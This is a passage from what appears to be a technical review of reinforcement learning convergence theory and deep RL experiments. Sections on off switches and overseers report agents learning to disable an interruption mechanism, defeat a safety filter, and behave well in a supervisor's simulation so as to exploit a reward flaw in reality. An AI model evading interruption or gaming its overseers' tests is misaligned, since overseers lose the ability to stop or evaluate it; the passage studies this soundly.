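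*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) used this property to prove that the plain method finds the best action in a bandit, a problem with a single state in which each choice ends the episode. If no two actions have the same expected reward and the step size is a small enough constant, the policy converges to the best action with probability 1, and its shortfall in expected reward eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*. Earlier theory guaranteed only convergence to a stationary point. This is a very weak guarantee for a softmax policy, because the gradient vanishes at every policy that always takes the same action, even the worst one.

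*Small steps no more* (2025) extended the proof to any constant step size. It also tested step sizes of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 on four actions with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, with ten runs of a million updates each. All the runs at 1 and 10 converged quickly, but one run at 100 and three at 1,000 were still far from the best reward at the end. The theorem implies that such runs will eventually recover, but it gives no limit on how long they may take.

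Guaranteed convergence to the best policy seems to require this slow rate. Mei and colleagues (2021) proved that an algorithm with no outside information about which action is best either converges to the best policy with probability 1 but no faster than 1/*t*, or converges faster but has some chance of failing. Their proof assumes that each action's reward is fixed, so it doesn't cover noisy rewards.

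### When the policy cannot represent everything

The guarantees so far require a separate score for every action. When actions share parameters, suboptimal local maxima can appear, as in the corridor with a single adjustable probability. In the worst case, there can be exponentially many.

It is natural to expect gradient ascent to do well when the shared parameters can fit the rewards closely. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, found that closeness of fit is the wrong test. Their examples have one state and four actions, with rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6. Each action has two fixed numbers, called features, and its softmax score is the first feature times a weight *w*₁ plus the second times a weight *w*₂. Three problems differ only in which action has which features:

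| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the action worth 9 | (0, −2) | (0, −2) | (−1, 0) |
| Features of the action worth 8 | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −2) |
| Features of the action worth 7 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Features of the action worth 6 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Smallest error in fitting the rewards | 14.2 | 14.3 | 14.6 |
| Reward reached by the softmax gradient | 9 | 8 | 9 |
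| Reward reached by the natural gradient | 9 | 9 | 8 |

The fitting error is nearly the same in all three problems and much larger than the differences between the rewards, but the outcomes differ from problem to problem. The outcomes also differ between the two methods, although both used exact gradients.

In these problems, the success of the softmax gradient depends on whether some weights rank the actions correctly. In problem 1, weights of −1 and −1 give scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2, which are wrong as estimates of the rewards but put the actions in the right order. In problem 2, no weights can do this. Ranking the action worth 9 above the one worth 8 requires *w*₂ to be negative, and ranking the action worth 7 above the one worth 6 requires *w*₁ to be negative. But when both weights are negative, the action worth 7 has a positive score and the action worth 8 has a negative one, so they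 are in the wrong order. The policy gets stuck on the action worth 8 because the expected reward is lower in the neighbouring regions, where the action worth 7 or the one worth 6 dominates.

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2023) proved that a correct ranking is sufficient if the features also meet a condition called non-domination. This condition requires each action to overlap with itself more than with any other action, where overlap is calculated by multiplying two actions' features pairwise and adding the products. The proof uses the fact that no update moves the weights backwards along the direction that ranks the actions correctly. Movement along this direction is proportional to the covariance between the rewards and the correctly ranked scores, which is never negative because the two have the same ranking.

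A perfect fit may not be enough without non-domination. In the paper's example, some weights reproduce the rewards of 4, 2 and −2 exactly, but gradient ascent from a particular starting point never settles on the best action. The two conditions together are sufficient but not necessary, since the softmax gradient also succeeded in a six-action problem where no weights rank the actions correctly.

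The version of the natural gradient in this paper fits the rewards by least squares and adds the fitted weights to the current ones. It succeeds from every starting point if and only if the fit ranks the best action first. In the earlier example, the value-based learner had to estimate rewards of 1 and 0.8 as *w* and 2*w*, and the best fit, *w* = 0.52, ranked the worse action first. On the same problem, this natural gradient would add a multiple of 0.52 to its parameter with every update and end up on the worse action, while the ordinary policy gradient finds the better one. A policy-gradient method can therefore make the same mistake as a value-based method if it computes its updates by fitting values.

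These results concern exact gradients in a single state. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the softmax result to sampled actions and noisy rewards under similar conditions on the features. Training converges with any constant step size, and the average shortfall over T updates eventually falls in proportion to ln(T)/T. Extending the ranking conditions to problems with many states remains difficult.

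### Neural policies and PPO

Proofs of global convergence for neural policies rely on strong assumptions. Agarwal and colleagues describe a 2019 analysis by Liu and others of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO. The analysis combines the reasoning behind the natural gradient with Cai and colleagues' methods for neural networks, and gives conditions under which TRPO returns a near-optimal policy. It does not explicitly cover networks that cannot represent the best policy. *Distributed Neural Policy Gradient Algorithm for Global Convergence* (2025) studies several agents that learn together over a network. It first proves convergence to a stationary point, and it relies on an assumption about how far the states and actions visited during training depart from each policy's long-run distribution.

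The guarantees are weaker for PPO as people use it. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) analyses PPO's repeated steps on each batch of data, including the reshuffling between passes. The first step follows an estimate of the true policy gradient, but later steps are biased. The paper proves that this bias is at most proportional to how far the parameters have moved since the agent collected the data. With small steps, the extra updates can therefore speed up learning without new data.

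Döring and colleagues' theorem bounds the smallest average squared gradient reached during training. The gradient can be small at a good policy, but also on a plateau or at a suboptimal local maximum. The bound also includes a term for the error in the critic's advantage estimates, which more training does not remove unless the critic improves. The version of PPO they analyse keeps the factor γ^t, which implementations usually omit, and clips probability ratios in the same way whether the advantage is positive or negative. They describe the constants in their bounds as huge, and offer the results as insight into PPO's structure, not as practical guidance.

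Huang and colleagues obtained global guarantees for simplified versions of PPO and of GRPO, a relative of PPO without a learned critic that developers use to train language models. The policies in their theorems are softmax functions of fixed, pretrained features. The main change is that the algorithm regularly resets the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy, instead of always measuring distance from the starting model. A strong penalty then keeps each round of training close to a policy that still produces optimal responses fairly often, and many small rounds can add up to a large change. The numbers of samples and updates needed depend on how often the starting model gives an optimal response, so coverage collapse no longer causes an exponential delay. In this analysis, the penalty makes the optimisation tractable and clipping limits the number of samples needed.

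### How the guarantees compare with those for Q-learning

Both methods' guarantees depend on coverage, but in a table, Q-learning's is stronger in some respects. With a discount factor of 0.99, fewer than 500 exact Bellman updates of the whole table cut the largest error a hundredfold, regardless of the number of states. Gradient ascent can need the astronomical number of updates in Li and colleagues' lower bound.

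With function approximation, a small enough step along the exact policy gradient raises expected return unless the gradient is zero. This is true of any policy that depends smoothly on its parameters, including many neural networks. Step 1 of the argument therefore holds, even where the policy class has local maxima that are not global and step 2 fails. Q-learning with approximation has no equivalent guarantee. When the single-weight learner above followed its exact average update, its reward per choice fell from 0.99 to 0.81, and smaller steps would only have slowed the decline.

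Practical policy-gradient methods keep this advantage only to the extent that their updates resemble the exact gradient. A poor critic can systematically lower expected return, as happened when Young and Sutton's actor-critic agents stopped taking the better of two paths.

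## Environments where the same reward teaches different policies

The guarantees for tabular Q-learning and exact softmax policy gradients both assume that the environment carries out the action the agent chose, and that the reward for an action doesn't depend on what else the policy might have done. If either assumption fails, different methods can learn different policies, and more data won't remove the difference.

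### When something overrides the agent's choice

Suppose an agent chooses between two routes, with no discounting. The long route gives a reward of 8. The short route leads to a gate, where going forward gives a reward of 10 and stopping gives 0. When the agent chooses "forward", a safety device makes it stop instead half the time.

Q-learning updates the estimate for the action the agent carried out. Overridden attempts therefore count as examples of "stop", and every "forward" that gets past the device earns 10, so the estimate for "forward" approaches 10. The target for taking the short route is the highest estimate at the gate, which is 10. Since 10 is more than 8, the agent takes the short route and earns 5 on average.

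A method that scores whole policies by their return settles on the long route, which earns 8, over the short route, which earns 5. Evolution strategies work this way, trying many slightly different policies and moving towards the ones that earned most. REINFORCE also settles on the long route, because it credits the choice of the short route with the return that followed, which averages 5 at best.

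The policy that Q-learning learns depends on how the programmer records an override. If the learner updated its value estimate for "forward" after every attempt, including overridden ones, the estimate would approach 5 and the agent would take the long route.

### Off switches and whisky

People may need to interrupt a robot without it learning to prevent interruptions. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong called an agent safely interruptible if it neither seeks nor avoids interruptions. They studied interruptions that temporarily replace the agent's policy with a fixed one, and showed that these don't change the policy Q-learning learns. Interruptions do change what Sarsa learns, since its target uses the action the agent takes next, unless the programmer modifies the algorithm. They also change what policy-gradient methods learn, although a simple modification can sometimes prevent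 this.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested deep networks on problems of this kind. In its off-switch environment, an agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. Its path crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of holding it in place until the episode ends. The agent can disable this mechanism by taking a longer path over a button. A2C, an actor-critic method, learned to press the button. As the 2016 theory predicted, Rainbow, an extension of DQN, did not respond to the interruptions. To get this result, Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow updated its value estimate for the action carried out instead of the one it had proposed.

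In Leike and colleagues' whisky-and-gold environment, an agent does worse if it ignores changes to its actions. Gold at the goal is worth 50, and the agent can drink whisky worth 5 on the way. Drinking raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so it acts mostly at random and takes much longer to reach the gold. Rainbow drank the whisky because its Q-learning target valued the state after drinking as if the agent could still walk straight to the goal. When they replaced this update with Sarsa's, the agent learned to avoid the whisky. They left A2C out of the comparison because it has no epsilon-greedy exploration rate for the whisky to change.

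They also had to switch off multi-step returns, a standard part of Rainbow that adds up the rewards from several steps before bootstrapping. With three-step returns, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Many practical versions of DQN use multi-step returns, so they may respond to overrides more than the theory of one-step Q-learning suggests.

### Which action the target uses

Leike and colleagues attributed the whisky result to the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed that this difference does not predict the outcome. They extended the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the action carried out. Their modified-action version adds a rule that gives the probability of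 carrying out each action, given the state and the agent's whole policy.

Sarsa becomes ambiguous in this setting, because "the action the agent takes next" could mean the action it chooses or the action it carries out. Langlois and Everitt call the first version virtual Sarsa and the second empirical Sarsa. Both are on-policy, but they give different answers in the route example:

| Method | Value of the short route | Route taken | Average return |
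|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | short | 5 |
| Virtual Sarsa | 10 | short | 5 |
| Empirical Sarsa | 5 | long | 8 |
| REINFORCE | at most 5 | long | 8 |
| Evolution strategy | 5 | long | 8 |

Each method's objective explains the pattern. Q-learning's objective is to satisfy the Bellman equation, which has no term for overrides, so its solution is the best policy for an environment without them. Virtual Sarsa has the same solution. Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one. Only direct maximisation of return accounts for all overrides.

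Langlois and Everitt proved matching convergence results for the tabular versions of these algorithms. Q-learning converges with probability 1 to the optimal values of the environment without overrides, provided that the agent carries out every action in every state infinitely often. Virtual Sarsa does the same if its policy also becomes greedy over time. With overrides, epsilon-greedy exploration no longer guarantees that the agent carries out every action, because the overrides may block an action every time the agent tries it.

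Empirical Sarsa converges only if its equations have a solution, and sometimes they have none. In one example, with a discount factor of 0.9, the agent can quit for a reward of 2, quit for −2, or continue for 1 and face the same choice again. If its policy is certain to continue, the environment carries out the −2 action instead. Continuing once is then worth 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, so quitting for 2 looks better. But if the policy has any chance of quitting for 2, the environment no longer overrides the agent's choice, and continuing looks better. So no policy is greedy with respect to its own values.

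The simulations agreed with the theory. On the off-switch task and a smaller version of the whisky task, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. A designer could get the desired behaviour on both tasks by choosing how to record each kind of override. For example, Q-learning would avoid the whisky if it recorded the action the agent chose before the whisky changed it.

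### An overseer that tests the policy first

Langlois and Everitt also built an environment in which the override depends on what the agent would do in a simulation. The agent asks for either a real task or a simulated one, and gets the other 10% of the time. It can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. Before allowing a real action, a supervisor runs the policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3.

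Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the environment:

| Method | Task requested | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | real | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulated | exploit | exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | real | complete | exploit | 2.7 |

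Requesting the real task and always completing it properly would earn 1.8. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa started with this honest policy because of how the code broke ties, then learned policies that earned less. Q-learning gives exploiting the real task a value of 3 because exploiting earns 3 when the supervisor allows it, and the aborted attempts count only against "abort".

The evolution strategy needed far more data but found the policy with the highest reward. That policy behaves well in the simulation so that the supervisor will let it exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that the Q-learning and virtual Sarsa agents may be preferable even though they earn less reward, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

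REINFORCE doesn't always learn the same policy as the evolution strategy. In another experiment, three actions gave rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the environment tended to select whichever actions the policy made unlikely. The best policy put most of its probability on the worst action, and the evolution strategy learned to do this, averaging a reward of 0.55. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best action and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices almost equally between the two better actions and averaged −0.54, although a uniformly random policy would have averaged 0. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work, but it is relevant that the policy-gradient formula assumes actions are drawn with the policy's own probabilities, which was not true here.

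### When the reward depends on the policy

The second departure from the standard model can occur without overrides. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driverless car that chooses each day between careful and aggressive driving. If other drivers don't know which style to expect, driving carefully may work better. But if they learn that the car always drives carefully, they may cut in front of it more often. The result of driving carefully today therefore depends on how the car generally drives.

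Bell and colleagues call such an environment a Newcomblike decision process, in which rewards and transitions can depend directly on the policy as well as on the state and action. They use the decision-theory term "ratifiable" to describe the policies where value-based learning can end. A policy is ratifiable if every action it ever takes has the highest expected return of the available actions, given that the agent follows this policy. The comparison holds fixed the environment's response to the policy, so it tests only whether a single different action would have done better.

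Their main theorem is that if a value-based agent converges to a policy, that policy must be ratifiable in all the states the agent keeps visiting. The theorem assumes that the agent becomes greedy over time and its estimates become accurate for the policy it converges to. If another action were better under the final policy, the agent's estimates would eventually reflect this and the agent would change its behaviour. The theorem also covers neural networks that meet these assumptions, so the result does not depend on the approximation errors that led to bad policies in earlier examples.

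### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. It can take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and left it empty otherwise.

Let *p* be the probability that the agent one-boxes. Suppose that the predictor knows *p* but not the outcome of the agent's random draw, so it makes an independent draw and predicts one-boxing with the same probability *p*. In millions of dollars, the opaque box then contains *p* on average, and

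value of one-boxing = *p*

value of two-boxing = *p* + 0.001

J(*p*) = *p* × *p* + (1 − *p*)(*p* + 0.001) = *p* + 0.001(1 − *p*)

The expected return J rises linearly with *p*, the probability of one-boxing, from 0.001 for an agent that always two-boxes to 1 for an agent that always one-boxes. But for every value of *p*, two-boxing is worth 0.001 more than one-boxing. Always two-boxing is therefore the only ratifiable policy, and the only one that a Q-learning agent can converge to if it keeps exploring.

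Bell and colleagues left policy-gradient methods to future work, but the calculation for REINFORCE is short. The derivation of the policy gradient treated the reward for each action as fixed. If the reward also depends on the policy, the product rule gives two terms:

∇J = Σ *r*(*a*) ∇π(*a*) + Σ π(*a*) ∇*r*(*a*)

REINFORCE estimates only the first term. Raising *p* moves probability from two-boxing to one-boxing, so this term equals *p* − (*p* + 0.001) = −0.001. The second term is 1, because raising *p* increases the expected contents of the opaque box at the same rate. The true slope is their sum, 0.999, but REINFORCE's average estimate is −0.001, so its average update moves towards two-boxing, as Q-learning does.

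With these payoffs, the error is easy to miss in practice. The opaque box contains either 0 or 1, so random variation is much larger than the slope of 0.001, and an individual run may wander for a long time. Bell and colleagues use payoffs that make the conflict clearer. One-boxing is worth 10*p* and two-boxing is worth 10*p* + 5, so the expected return is 5 + 5*p*. The true slope is 5, but REINFORCE's estimate averages −5, so its average step is the right size but in the wrong direction.

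So step 1 of the argument, that each update pushes the policy towards higher expected return, fails here even for REINFORCE with exact averages and small steps. Black-box policy search avoids the error because it does not divide the return into values for separate actions. It can run the agent at *p* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.6, observe average returns of 0.5005 and 0.6004, and move towards the larger *p*.

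The lost reward can be much greater than in Newcomb's problem. In another example from Bell and colleagues, the first action always gives 1 more reward than the second, but both rewards are reduced by 100(*p* − 0.5)², where *p* is the probability of the first action. The best policy has *p* = 0.505 and gets a reward of about 0.50. Because the first action is always better by 1, Q-learning and REINFORCE both move towards taking it every time, which gives a reward of −24.

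A less accurate predictor weakens the case for one-boxing. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) put $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one. Their agent scored whole policies and one-boxed when the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the optimal threshold. They gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The usual policy gradient with respect to the probability of one-boxing would be −1 at every level of accuracy, because two-boxing always adds $1 to whatever the opaque box contains.

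Unlike in the corridor, less exploration can help here. Bell and colleagues proved that if an agent stops trying some actions, its final policy has to meet only a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes are equally good. A policy that always takes the same action meets this condition automatically, so an agent that one-boxes and never tries two-boxing can keep earning 1.

### When learning has nowhere to settle

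Bell and colleagues proved that a ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, but the agent may be unable to reach it. In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death predicts the agent's policy and goes to the city where he expects to find the agent. In their version, Death picks each city with the same probability as the agent does, and the agent receives a reward of 10 for escaping him. Choosing each city half the time is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. An epsilon-greedy agent whose epsilon shrinks to zero always favours one city or the other, so it never converges.

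Policy-gradient and value-based methods differ in this problem. If *p* is the probability of choosing Damascus, the true slope of expected return is 20 − 40*p*, and REINFORCE's estimate is 10 − 20*p*. The estimate is always half the true slope, so it has the same sign and is zero at the same *p*, and small average updates lead to the best policy. Softmax value-based agents can also mix their actions. In an uneven version of the problem, where the best policy chooses Aleppo two thirds of the time, Bell and colleagues found that these agents reliably converged to it if their temperature fell slowly enough.

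Leike and colleagues had seen a similar contrast in one of their gridworlds. In one room, an opponent used the agent's past choices to predict which of two boxes it would open, and put the reward in the other. A2C learned to randomise and did almost as well as possible. Rainbow repeatedly walked into a wall until a random exploratory move took it to one of the boxes. This worked fairly well at first, but failed once the exploration rate dropped to about 0.01.

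Softmax agents can also fail to converge. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability, but learning pushes the agent away from any nearby policy. They proved that value-based agents that meet certain conditions, including some softmax agents, almost surely never converge in this problem. Even the long-run frequency of each action may not settle. They had agents play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copied their probabilities, scoring 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. Epsilon-greedy agents cycled between the actions, with each cycle longer than the last. Bell and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the frequencies never converge in this game.

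### Learning how the environment responds

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) introduced a separate line of research, of the same name, that studies similar problems. It calls a policy performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment that results from deploying it, a condition closely related to ratifiability. In Newcomb's problem, always two-boxing is stable because the opaque box is then empty, whereas always one-boxing is unstable because the box is then full and taking both would earn $1,000 more. The paper proves that repeated retraining, with the environment held fixed during each round, converges to a stable policy under certain assumptions.

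Ordinary policy gradients also tend toward stable policies. Mandal (2026) proved in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* that the gradient computed with the environment held fixed gives no direction of improvement exactly when the policy is locally stable, a weaker form of stability. Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025) proved in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* that, in one class of games, several agents using policy gradients independently approach a stable equilibrium. These results support the calculation for REINFORCE, since a stable policy can be far from optimal.

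Other researchers have changed the algorithm to target the best policy instead. Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, proved a version of the policy-gradient theorem that accounts for the environment's response and built an algorithm on it. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the full gradient by comparing the returns of nearby policies, each in the environment it produces. They proved that their algorithm gets close to the best policy in a reasonable number of steps. The proof assumes that the environment changes smoothly with the policy, the agent visits every state often enough, and a bonus for random behaviour is strong relative to the environment's response. The bonus is part of the objective, so the algorithm approaches the best policy for reward and randomness combined.

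### How closely real training resembles these cases

Overrides are common in robotics, where engineers limit a robot's actions to prevent damage and human overseers sometimes take control. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment in which an agent learned to defeat a filter meant to block its dangerous actions. Whether an algorithm reinforces this behaviour depends partly on how the programmer records blocked actions.

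Policy-gradient training for language models usually uses the probability of the text the model wrote. If a filter blocks a command, the model's output is still the recorded action and the block is part of the environment's response, so the standard update accounts for the filter's effect on reward. Q-learning's indifference to overrides therefore gives little reason to expect a language model trained this way to ignore an off switch.

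Direct evidence on this is limited. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the gridworlds to text. Without training on the off-switch task, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got close to the maximum safety score, but only because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked onto it. They then trained smaller models with GRPO on four other gridworlds. None of these gridworlds overrides the agent's actions, so the results do not show how training would affect a model's response to interruption.

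Policy-dependent rewards are less common during training. An Atari game or a program that checks mathematical answers gives the same reward for the same behaviour, regardless of what else the policy might have done. Rewards depend on the policy when people or other learning systems adapt to the agent. For example, users of a recommendation system may avoid a video they would enjoy because they expect to see many more like it afterwards. Bell and colleagues believe that such effects are widespread but that most real situations are only partly Newcomblike, as with a driverless car, where most of the surroundings respond only to what the car does.

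Developers can also add a form of policy search around the main algorithm by training several models and keeping the one with the best total performance in tests. Like the evolution strategy, this selection can favour a policy that behaves well in tests and exploits a flaw elsewhere, even if the update rule that trained each model would not have moved towards it. With only a few candidates, however, the search is much weaker than an evolution strategy that evaluates policies over millions of steps.

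## Experiments on deep networks

Experiments on Atari games and simulated robots test whether deep networks have the same problems as the small, purpose-built examples above. The best possible return is usually unknown, so experimenters instead measure things such as how well the updates follow the gradient, or how the final policy compares with the best episodes the agent has played.

### Inflated values in DQN

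In theory, the deadly triad can make DQN's estimates grow without limit. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, varied each ingredient to see how often this happens. To weaken bootstrapping, they used multi-step returns of 3 or 10 steps instead of 1. To make the data more off-policy, they used prioritised replay, which samples transitions with large TD errors more often. They also compared four network sizes and four ways of computing the target. They ran each of the 336 combinations three times on each of 57 Atari games, for about 20 million frames per run.

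They could detect impossible estimates without knowing the true action values. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 in absolute value. They counted a run as "soft divergence" if any estimate exceeded that bound.

The estimates did not grow without limit in any of the runs, but soft divergence was common, occurring in 61% of the runs that used plain Q-learning with no target network. Double Q-learning, which picks the next action with the current network but takes its value from the target network, reduced the rate to about 10%. It helps partly because plain Q-learning uses the highest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high. If two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 at random, the higher estimate averages 0.5. A second network with independent errors would value the chosen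 action at 0 on average. The two networks in double Q-learning do not have independent errors, so some of the bias remains.

The amount of bootstrapping mattered most. With one-step targets, 94% of plain Q-learning runs soft-diverged, compared with 21% when the agent added up ten steps of reward. Heavier prioritisation raised the rate from 52% to 77%. Plain Q-learning soft-diverged in 53% of runs with small networks and 67% with larger ones. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to be more stable, because a network with a separate value for every state could not diverge.

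Estimates often rose past a million early in training and later fell back below 100. The paper reproduces this pattern in the two-state problem with estimates *w* and 2*w* by adding a second learned number, *u*, so that the estimates become *w*(1 + *u*) and *w*(2 + *u*). They first rise as if diverging, then fall to the correct value of 0. The extra number can help partly because raising *u* brings the ratio of the two estimates closer to 1, so the target no longer rises faster than the estimate being adjusted towards it.

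Settings with inflated value estimates usually scored worse, but some plain Q-learning runs had estimates of around 1,000 and still played reasonably well, which suggests that their ranking of the actions was roughly right. The best-scoring combination used plain Q-learning, the least stable target, with ten-step returns, a large network and no prioritisation. The theory was right about which ingredients cause instability, but it did not predict how often a network would recover from it.

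### Policy churn

The ranking of actions is surprisingly unstable. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often a single update changes the greedy action. At moments in training when the target network was exactly one update behind the current network, they gave both networks a batch of states from the replay buffer and counted the states in which the highest-valued action differed between the two.

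Schaul and colleagues did this for two agents on 15 Atari games, with three runs each. The greedy action changed in about 9% of states per update for Double DQN, which is DQN with the double Q-learning target, and in about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. Each Double DQN update used only 32 transitions. They also asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the true figure is about one. Over the ten million updates of a typical run, the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times.

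Most of these changes cannot be improvements. Late in training on Pong, when the policy was arguably optimal, about 5% of greedy actions still changed with every update. By comparison, a network learning to recognise handwritten digits changes its answer for an average image only about ten times during training.

Churn can nevertheless help the agent, because acting on a constantly changing policy is a form of exploration. To separate this effect from that of epsilon-greedy exploration, Schaul and colleagues trained Double DQN in four ways, with three runs of each per game:

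| Random actions | Network that chooses the other actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | current network | the usual performance |
| none, after the first 2% of training | current network | good performance in many games |
| 1% | target network, refreshed every 120,000 frames | sometimes worse |
| none, after the first 2% of training | target network, refreshed every 120,000 frames | collapse in most games |

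Far less churn would be enough for this purpose. The agent kept most of the benefit when it chose actions using a copy of the network refreshed about every 1,000 updates.

They then looked for the cause by continuing to train a good agent under altered conditions. Churn stayed high when they fixed the data distribution, and also when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with actual returns. It fell sharply only when they froze the features and trained just a linear function on top of them. Churn therefore most likely occurs because noisy updates to a deep network also change its outputs for states that were not in the batch.

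In Gopalan and Thoppe's small problems, endless switching between greedy policies could keep Q-learning at a poor average return. On Atari, the greedy policy changes much faster while scores rise. Frequent policy changes are therefore not evidence of failure, but they make it hard to think of DQN as improving steadily towards one best policy.

### How closely PPO follows the gradient

Policy-gradient methods are more plausibly described as climbing towards higher expected reward than deep Q-learning is, but only to the extent that their gradient estimates are accurate. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) tested the accuracy of these estimates for PPO and its predecessor TRPO on simulated robots. Standard implementations estimate each gradient from about 2,000 state-action pairs. The paper compared these estimates with a reference gradient computed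 from ten million pairs collected by the same policy.

They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions agree and 0 when they are at right angles. On the task of making a humanoid robot walk, the usual estimates agreed poorly with the reference, and the agreement got worse as training went on. Sometimes the similarity was zero or negative. The agents' returns still rose throughout training. This can happen because a very small step with a cosine similarity of 0.1 brings a tenth of the improvement of an equally long step in the right direction, and PPO takes many steps.

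The critic had a similar weakness. Ilyas and colleagues found that, on a two-legged walking task, the value network fitted its training targets well but its estimates were off by about 50% from the actual returns. The targets contain the network's own earlier estimates, so a good fit to them doesn't guarantee accurate values. Agents that used this inaccurate critic as a baseline still earned almost ten times more reward than agents with no baseline.

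The experimenters also plotted the surrogate and the true return along the direction of an update. The two rose together early in training, but later, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the true return. With about a million state-action pairs per update, this mismatch largely disappeared for TRPO but remained for PPO, so noise alone cannot explain PPO's mismatch.

Step 1 of the argument, that each update pushes the policy towards higher expected return, is therefore false for many PPO updates. It held only as a tendency over whole runs, in which the helpful updates outweighed the harmful ones. Ilyas and colleagues add that their agents finished far below the maximum reward.

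### When PPO stops learning

Some agents get worse after learning a good policy. In reinforcement learning, the data that a network trains on keeps changing, and after long training the network may lose its ability to learn anything new. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) studied it in PPO on Atari games and simulated robots.

The study tracked each network's feature rank, roughly the number of independent ways its internal responses vary across inputs. A network with a low feature rank treats many different states as nearly the same. During PPO training, feature rank fell and the network became less able to fit new targets. Both effects were stronger when the data changed more. Eventually the policy's performance collapsed, whether or not the critic was still working well.

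PPO's clipping doesn't rule this out, because it only stops an action's own updates from pushing its probability further past the limit. Updates for other states can still change that probability through shared weights, and they change it more when the network represents the states similarly. *No Representation, No Trust* reports that poorer features weaken the limit on policy changes, and that larger policy changes in turn damage the features. Penalising changes in the features made the collapse less severe.

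### What agents find and what they learn from it

A low final score has two possible explanations. The agent may never have come across good behaviour, or it may have come across it and failed to learn from it. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, separates the two by comparing the final policy with the agent's own best episodes:

gap = (best − final) / (best − initial)

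Here "best" is the average return of the top 5% of episodes the agent generated during training, "final" is the average return of the learned policy, and "initial" is that of the untrained policy. A gap of 0 means the learned policy does as well as the agent's best experience, and a gap of 1 means it does no better than the untrained policy.

Berseth ran DQN and PPO with four random seeds on Atari-5, a set of five games chosen to represent the full collection. The gap was about 0.68 for both algorithms. If an untrained agent scored 0 and its best episodes during training averaged 1,000, a gap of 0.68 would mean the final policy averaged 320. The paper's overall summary gives a slightly smaller difference, with the best experience two to three times as good as the learned performance.

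Forgetting does not explain the gap, because the gap was about as large when Berseth counted only recent episodes, which DQN still had in its replay buffer. DQN earned more than PPO on these games but had a larger gap to its recent experience, so Berseth expects better exploration to help PPO more than DQN. The gap also varied widely between tasks. PPO had almost none on HalfCheetah, an easy running task. On Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, the average return stayed near zero even though good episodes were not unusual.

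Luck accounts for some of this. Suppose a policy's returns follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 30. Its top 5% of episodes then average about 162, which gives a gap of 0.38 if the untrained policy scored 0. Even an optimal policy would show a gap in a game of chance.

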